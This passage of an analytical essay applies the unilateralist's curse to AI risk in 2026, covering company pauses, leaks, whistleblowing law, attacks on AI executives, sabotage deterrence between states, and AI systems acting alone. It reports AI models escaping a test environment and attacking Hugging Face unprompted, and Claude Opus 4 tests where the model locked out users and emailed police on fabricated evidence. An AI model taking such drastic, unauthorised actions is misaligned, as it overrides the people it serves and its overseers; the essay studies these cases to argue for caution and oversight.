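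Mowshowitz thinks that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's resignation did attract attention. Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*) recounts that the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that month whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied in part that Coxon had not been concerned mainly with Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. There is less evidence that the resignation changed what Anthropic did. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down in the same month, but the reasons he gives are the acceleration of AI research since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being instructed to.

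Decker fears that a general demand to quit would lead AI companies to stop listening to warnings. If critics hold that no decent person may work for such a company, he argues, its managers will conclude that these critics would oppose AI whatever the evidence. An employee who quits can avoid much of this by stating what would have been enough to make them stay.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. METR was investigating the attack on Hugging Face that month. OpenAI began a broader pause on 20 September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access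 to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

No rival is known to have stopped in response to either pause, but neither was a real test of Irving's proposal. OpenAI stopped the second time because it had found a fault, and its account describes repairs and new controls rather than an offer to competitors. A company that stops to fix a fault wouldn't expect rivals to stop too unless their systems had the same fault. The September pause shows that a leading company can halt its most important work for eleven days and then resume. This is some evidence against the fear that any company that stops will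 be unable to restart, though eleven days is far too short to show how a six-month pause would affect a company.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and usually takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's files against theft and to improve the model's alignment. A reader of the post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, much as Irving recommends.

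Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's model suggests that, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since a delay may take away much of a company's commercial lead and still do little to slow the technology. Lifland expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's measures, a trial rule that the company must wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. He estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require of all frontier companies, would delay it by about two months.

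Rivals could not have joined Anthropic's pause when it began because they did not know about it. The public learned of it on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that wants others to follow has to announce its pause in advance and let outsiders check it. Anthropic has a way to allow such checks, because in September it unilaterally committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first and the benefits would be lost, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

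On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

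"Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The companies could find out how many with an anonymous ballot, which would also help correct for the optimism of the few people who make the final decision. Employees see the same evidence and work for the same company, so their votes would not be independent, but they know more about the unreleased models than anyone else the companies could ask.

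Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse and would look like a pause to customers. But a company that uses such a model to build the next one is still advancing, and outsiders would know less about its progress. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Which step is the drastic one

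The curse supports SURA if continuing is the drastic step, and Alexander if stopping is. Building an AI that its makers may not be able to control is clearly drastic, because the effects could be permanent and would fall on people who never agreed to it. But a company builds such an AI one training run at a time, and each run may look like a small addition to the last, so it is harder to say when the company takes the drastic step.

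Whether stopping is drastic depends largely on whether people can undo it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if people stopped AI, there is little risk they would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares people who fear this to a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on investment momentum that would be difficult to rebuild, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest. wolajacy also thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

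The worry about investment is reasonable for a long halt by the whole industry. It is much weaker for one company that stops for a few months while its competitors continue, since investors can fund them instead. The company may permanently lose its lead, but this matters to everyone else only to the extent that it really is safer than whoever takes over.

A company that builds an uncontrollable AI imposes the result on everybody, as the scientist who mentions the virus does, but a company that stops cannot make the others stop, even if it is the most pessimistic of them. Its rivals' decision to continue is also poor evidence that stopping is a mistake, because profit would lead them to continue either way, and some may be waiting for another company to stop first.

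For people who think the next few generations of AI carry a substantial risk of catastrophe, the curse is a stronger reason against continuing alone than against stopping alone. It gives them a fairly good reason to try reversible pauses, but a much weaker one to stop permanently whatever happens, because a permanent stop could also be drastic if the remaining companies are far more dangerous. Someone who agrees with Decker that there is no such risk for three years can accept this and still want the companies to continue, because the curse concerns harmful steps and Decker doesn't think the next few models are harmful.

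An actor can correct for the curse by supposing that everyone else has declined and asking whether the step still looks worthwhile. A company that says it builds dangerous AI only because others would do so anyway should answer that it would stop if they had all stopped. It could promise this publicly now. The promise would require nothing of the company unless its rivals did stop, and would give each of them one less reason to continue. Soares says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility also has a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

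## Individuals, governments and AI systems that might act alone

Actors outside the companies' boardrooms could also take drastic steps if they believed a takeoff was near. Any of thousands of individuals could leak a secret or attack somebody, and a few governments could sabotage a rival's AI project. An AI system might act without permission. These groups differ in how many members could act, how much one of them could do alone, and what restrains them.

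### Leaks

Disclosing company secrets fits the 2016 model closely, because one person can do it alone and nobody can undo it. In February 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA with researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the model's files online. Anybody could then copy them, no matter how many other researchers had kept them private. People still disagree about whether the leak did harm, and Meta released the next version openly that July.

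An employee today could do much more damage by leaking the files of a frontier model or a method for making AI improve itself. Contracts, criminal law and internal security discourage this, and companies can limit how many people have access. These measures are also needed against spies and thieves, and a company that catches someone can't always tell whether that person is a spy, a thief or a well-meaning employee.

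In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI had found a hidden device in a conference room and used its own AI models to help identify who had put it there. The attorney general called this an attempt to steal sensitive communications, but prosecutors didn't say in the criminal complaint what the engineer wanted the recordings for. The case is a poor example of the curse because there is no public evidence that he acted out of conscience or expected a takeoff.

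### Lawful whistleblowing

An employee who takes evidence of danger to a regulator leaves the decision to the regulator, who can hear the company's side, ask other experts and keep any dangerous details secret. In the earlier example of five people, at least one wrongly favours a harmful step 58% of the time. If they can only report to a regulator who judges as well as they do and makes independent mistakes, the harmful step goes ahead only 9% of the time. A good step still goes ahead 84% of the time.

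This depends on the regulator being willing and able to act. Ellsberg, for instance, went to the newspapers only after senators he had approached declined to release the Pentagon Papers. It also depends on employees being able to report a danger without ruining their careers.

AI whistleblowers have patchy legal protection in the United States. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Laws for private employees mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but much of what worries AI employees is legal. For example, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. If someone at OpenAI had warned the government beforehand that this might happen, it is unclear whether the law would have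 protected them.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not be protected.

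The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Both were still proposals in August. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports of breaches of the EU AI Act.

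Companies can also discourage employees from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites alleged agreements of this kind as a reason for the bill. Retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

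A low threshold for protected reports will produce more false alarms. That is acceptable when the reports go to a regulator, who can investigate and dismiss a false alarm with modest effort. The threshold for publishing a secret should be much higher, because publication cannot be undone.

### Threats and violence

Far more people could commit violence against AI companies than could leak a secret, because violence requires no inside knowledge. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's San Francisco offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the co-founder had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. The co-founder was still missing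 in April 2026.

On 10 April 2026 someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. No one was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan that day at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document in which he called for the killing of AI executives and investors and asked others to join him.

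Prosecutors allege that the suspect acted out of fear of AI. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that court documents quote him on "our impending extinction". Goldman adds that four months before the attack, a message linked to him was posted on a server run by the campaign group PauseAI. It read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." If he wrote it, he believed that the chance to act was closing.

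His lawyer disputes the prosecutors' account. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the lawyer blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", the Associated Press (2026) reported. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He may not have acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf.

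Other incidents have less to do with a takeoff, or nothing at all. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note opposing data centres, but police had not confirmed a motive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). One man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over what he claimed was a theft. In South Korea, police raided the home of a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters while talking to its chatbot, apparently as a joke after its answers annoyed him (AFP, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*,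 2026). Counting all of these as violence by people who fear extinction would greatly exaggerate the problem.

Safety and protest groups immediately condemned the April attack. The head of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk and is PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public server in about two years and never had a role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

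Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that people who keep predicting imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers without calling for violence. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone and nobody would urge them to show restraint.

Both effects are possible, and either could change the risk of an attack. Suppose a million people believe that AI will soon kill everyone, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a violent attack in a given year. Almost all of them would refuse to hurt anyone, but the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. If the number of believers doubles and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 86%. If a movement doubles the number of believers but its rules and example cut each person's chance of violence to a quarter of what it was, the chance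 of at least one attack falls to 39%.

Nobody knows these figures for AI. The suspect's exchange with Stop AI could support either side. The forum's rule kept such talk out, but it may also have ended his contact with people who could have argued against violence. The calculation does show that one attack is poor evidence about what most people in a movement believe, because a large enough movement will probably include someone violent.

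The 2016 model fits violence badly because it describes people who weigh the common good and make ordinary errors. Someone in a psychotic crisis can't correct their judgment by asking why others have not acted. Other people can still help by responding to threats early, as police, friends and moderators sometimes do.

Murdering an executive would be a terrible wrong, and it wouldn't stop AI development, because the company would appoint a successor and its rivals would carry on. In the closing-rate model, a step that gains almost nothing is unjustified however little time is left. Violence also harms peaceful campaigns. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and had to spend part of the trip answering questions about it.

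### Governments that threaten sabotage

Only a few governments could seriously damage another country's AI project, but those governments could do far more damage than any individual. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such damage as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

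Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state which lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop any state that sought dominance. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as striking data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. They want states to keep it stable by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

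If the threat works, no state races for dominance and none carries out sabotage. But each government has to judge for itself whether a rival is bidding for dominance, and a single mistaken government can start an attack. This is a unilateralist situation, and we can estimate how often it would lead to a mistaken attack.

Suppose five states watch a sixth. Each collects evidence with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The evidence is on average two standard deviations stronger if the sixth state is making a real bid for dominance than if its project is harmless. Each of the five attacks if its own evidence passes a threshold. The table shows the results for three thresholds.

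| Chance that one state attacks a harmless project | Chance that at least one of five does | Chance that at least one of five attacks a real bid |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 52% |

If every state uses the first threshold, a country with a harmless project has a 23% chance of being attacked. If the states judge again every year, the chance rises to 72% over five years. Such attacks do harm, and the risk of them weakens the deterrent, because a country gains less from restraint if its rivals may attack it anyway.

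The second threshold is much better because it cuts the false alarms from 23% to 5% and still catches nine out of ten real bids. Each state can demand stronger evidence because four others are also watching, which is the same correction Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But a state that doesn't trust the others to act won't rely on them, and if every state leaves the dangerous work to somebody else, a real bid may succeed. Governments that share intelligence will also share errors, so their judgments will be less independent than was assumed for the table.

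The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a false alarm can lead to a preventive attack. The United States and Britain said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They could not win the Security Council's approval, and invaded with a few allies. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Several governments that opposed the war had also suspected that Iraq had such weapons, so they shared much of the error but disagreed about what to do.

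An attack can backfire even if it hits its target. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi sources and concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined weapons programme. A state whose data centre has been sabotaged might likewise move its AI research somewhere harder to find.

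Critics of the deterrence proposal have focused on how hard it would be to recognise a bid. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, while a saboteur would have to strike before the danger appeared, on uncertain evidence, and couldn't be sure the sabotage would work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss real breakthroughs and mistake ordinary work for dangerous work. Abecassis, of MIRI, thinks the proposal's main warning sign, AI that largely takes over AI research, is too vague and would come too late.

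Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states can learn much about rival projects, because AI companies employ thousands of people and are vulnerable to spies. States have also deterred each other for decades without exact red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race is dangerous and a treaty needs some means of enforcement.

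The last point is strong, because a treaty that nobody would enforce might not stop a determined state. The answer about spying is weaker. Even METR, with authorised access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure the company's acceleration precisely. A foreign intelligence agency would probably see less and would also have to judge the government's intentions. Spies may find out that a large project exists, but its existence is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

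The danger depends partly on what governments do when they are unsure. A state that responds to a false alarm by asking for an inspection does far less harm than one that bombs a data centre. States could agree in advance that suspicion alone justifies only a demand for inspection, and that anything more requires several of them to reach the same conclusion from separate evidence. A very fast takeoff might leave too little time to inspect and compare evidence, so states would need to have the inspectors and rules ready beforehand.

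### AI systems that act on their own judgment

An AI system could also come to believe that it must do something drastic for the common good. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 was given access to a computer system, shown evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and told to take initiative. The model often locked users out of the system or emailed journalists and the police. The testers had made up the evidence, so the model was acting on false information that it had no easy way to check.

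An AI can break its limits without being a unilateralist in this sense. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems was taking a cybersecurity test, as Sayidali and colleagues note, and nothing suggests that it was trying to protect the public. Better judgment about the common good would not by itself prevent that kind of failure.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to disagree with the people it works for, including Anthropic, and to refuse to help with something it considers wrong. Claude should express disagreement by raising concerns, suggesting alternatives, asking for authorisation or declining to take part. It should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, once a model has tried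 everything else. For now it wants Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

Several of Anthropic's reasons concern the model's situation rather than its values. Claude often can't check who it is talking to or find out what else is going on, and it may be unable to consult a colleague. People also try to deceive it. An employee who finds signs of fraud can spend a week making discreet enquiries, but a model may have only the documents someone chose to show it.

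This rule is stricter than the principle of conformity, under which an actor with strong enough evidence should still go ahead. Anthropic admits that a model that never goes rogue won't do so even when going rogue would be right. It accepts this because people can't yet reliably tell an AI with good motives and sound reasoning from one without them. If developers allowed exceptions for good causes, a misaligned model or a well-meaning but mistaken one could use them too.

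OpenAI reaches a similar position in a different way. A 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, told models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing laws and morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people want, but OpenAI thinks more capable models also need judgment for situations instructions don't cover.

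That judgment is for working out what people intend, so it does little to justify a drastic step that they would reject. But a model might misread their intentions. Someone who tells an agent to protect a company's network "at all costs" probably doesn't want it to attack other people's computers. A model that asks first when a possible action is drastic and the instructions are unclear will avoid most of these mistakes, though asking causes some delay.

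Training may fail to instil the rules in either document, so developers also need to limit what their models can access and monitor the models' behaviour.

### Many copies, one judge

A widely used model may run as millions of copies at once. Because the copies have the same training and weights, they are less independent as potential unilateralists than the employees of a large company, who have different experiences and tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic mentions the copies' similarity in its constitution as a reason for caution, since their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake is repeated many times.

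Suppose a thousand copies of a model receive the same misleading evidence. If the model has a flaw that makes this evidence convincing, nearly all of the copies will be convinced. A thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as only about 1.1 independent opinions, so a vote among them would add little. A company that wants an independent opinion on a model's proposed action should ask a person, or at least a model that another developer trained differently. That model may still share some errors, because developers train on much of the same text.

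The copies usually face different situations, so even a very rare mistake will happen often. If a model wrongly takes a drastic step in one of every million chances it gets, and it gets five million chances a day, it will do so about five times a day. A human official with the same error rate might go a whole career without making the mistake. Anyone who wants to trigger the mistake can also try different stories on one copy after another, and a story that works on one will probably work on the rest.

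Refusals are correlated too. If a company relies on one model for most of its research and the model wrongly concludes that a project is dangerous, every copy may decline to help. This gives the model something close to a veto. But people can see a refusal, ask for the reasons, and use another model or do the work themselves, which they would have no chance to do if the model covertly tried to sabotage the project.

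A developer that finds a fault in a model's judgment can retrain the model and replace every copy within days, whereas nobody can change the minds of a thousand employees or five governments at once. But a mistake in the retraining, or a deliberate change by someone inside the company, would also reach every copy.
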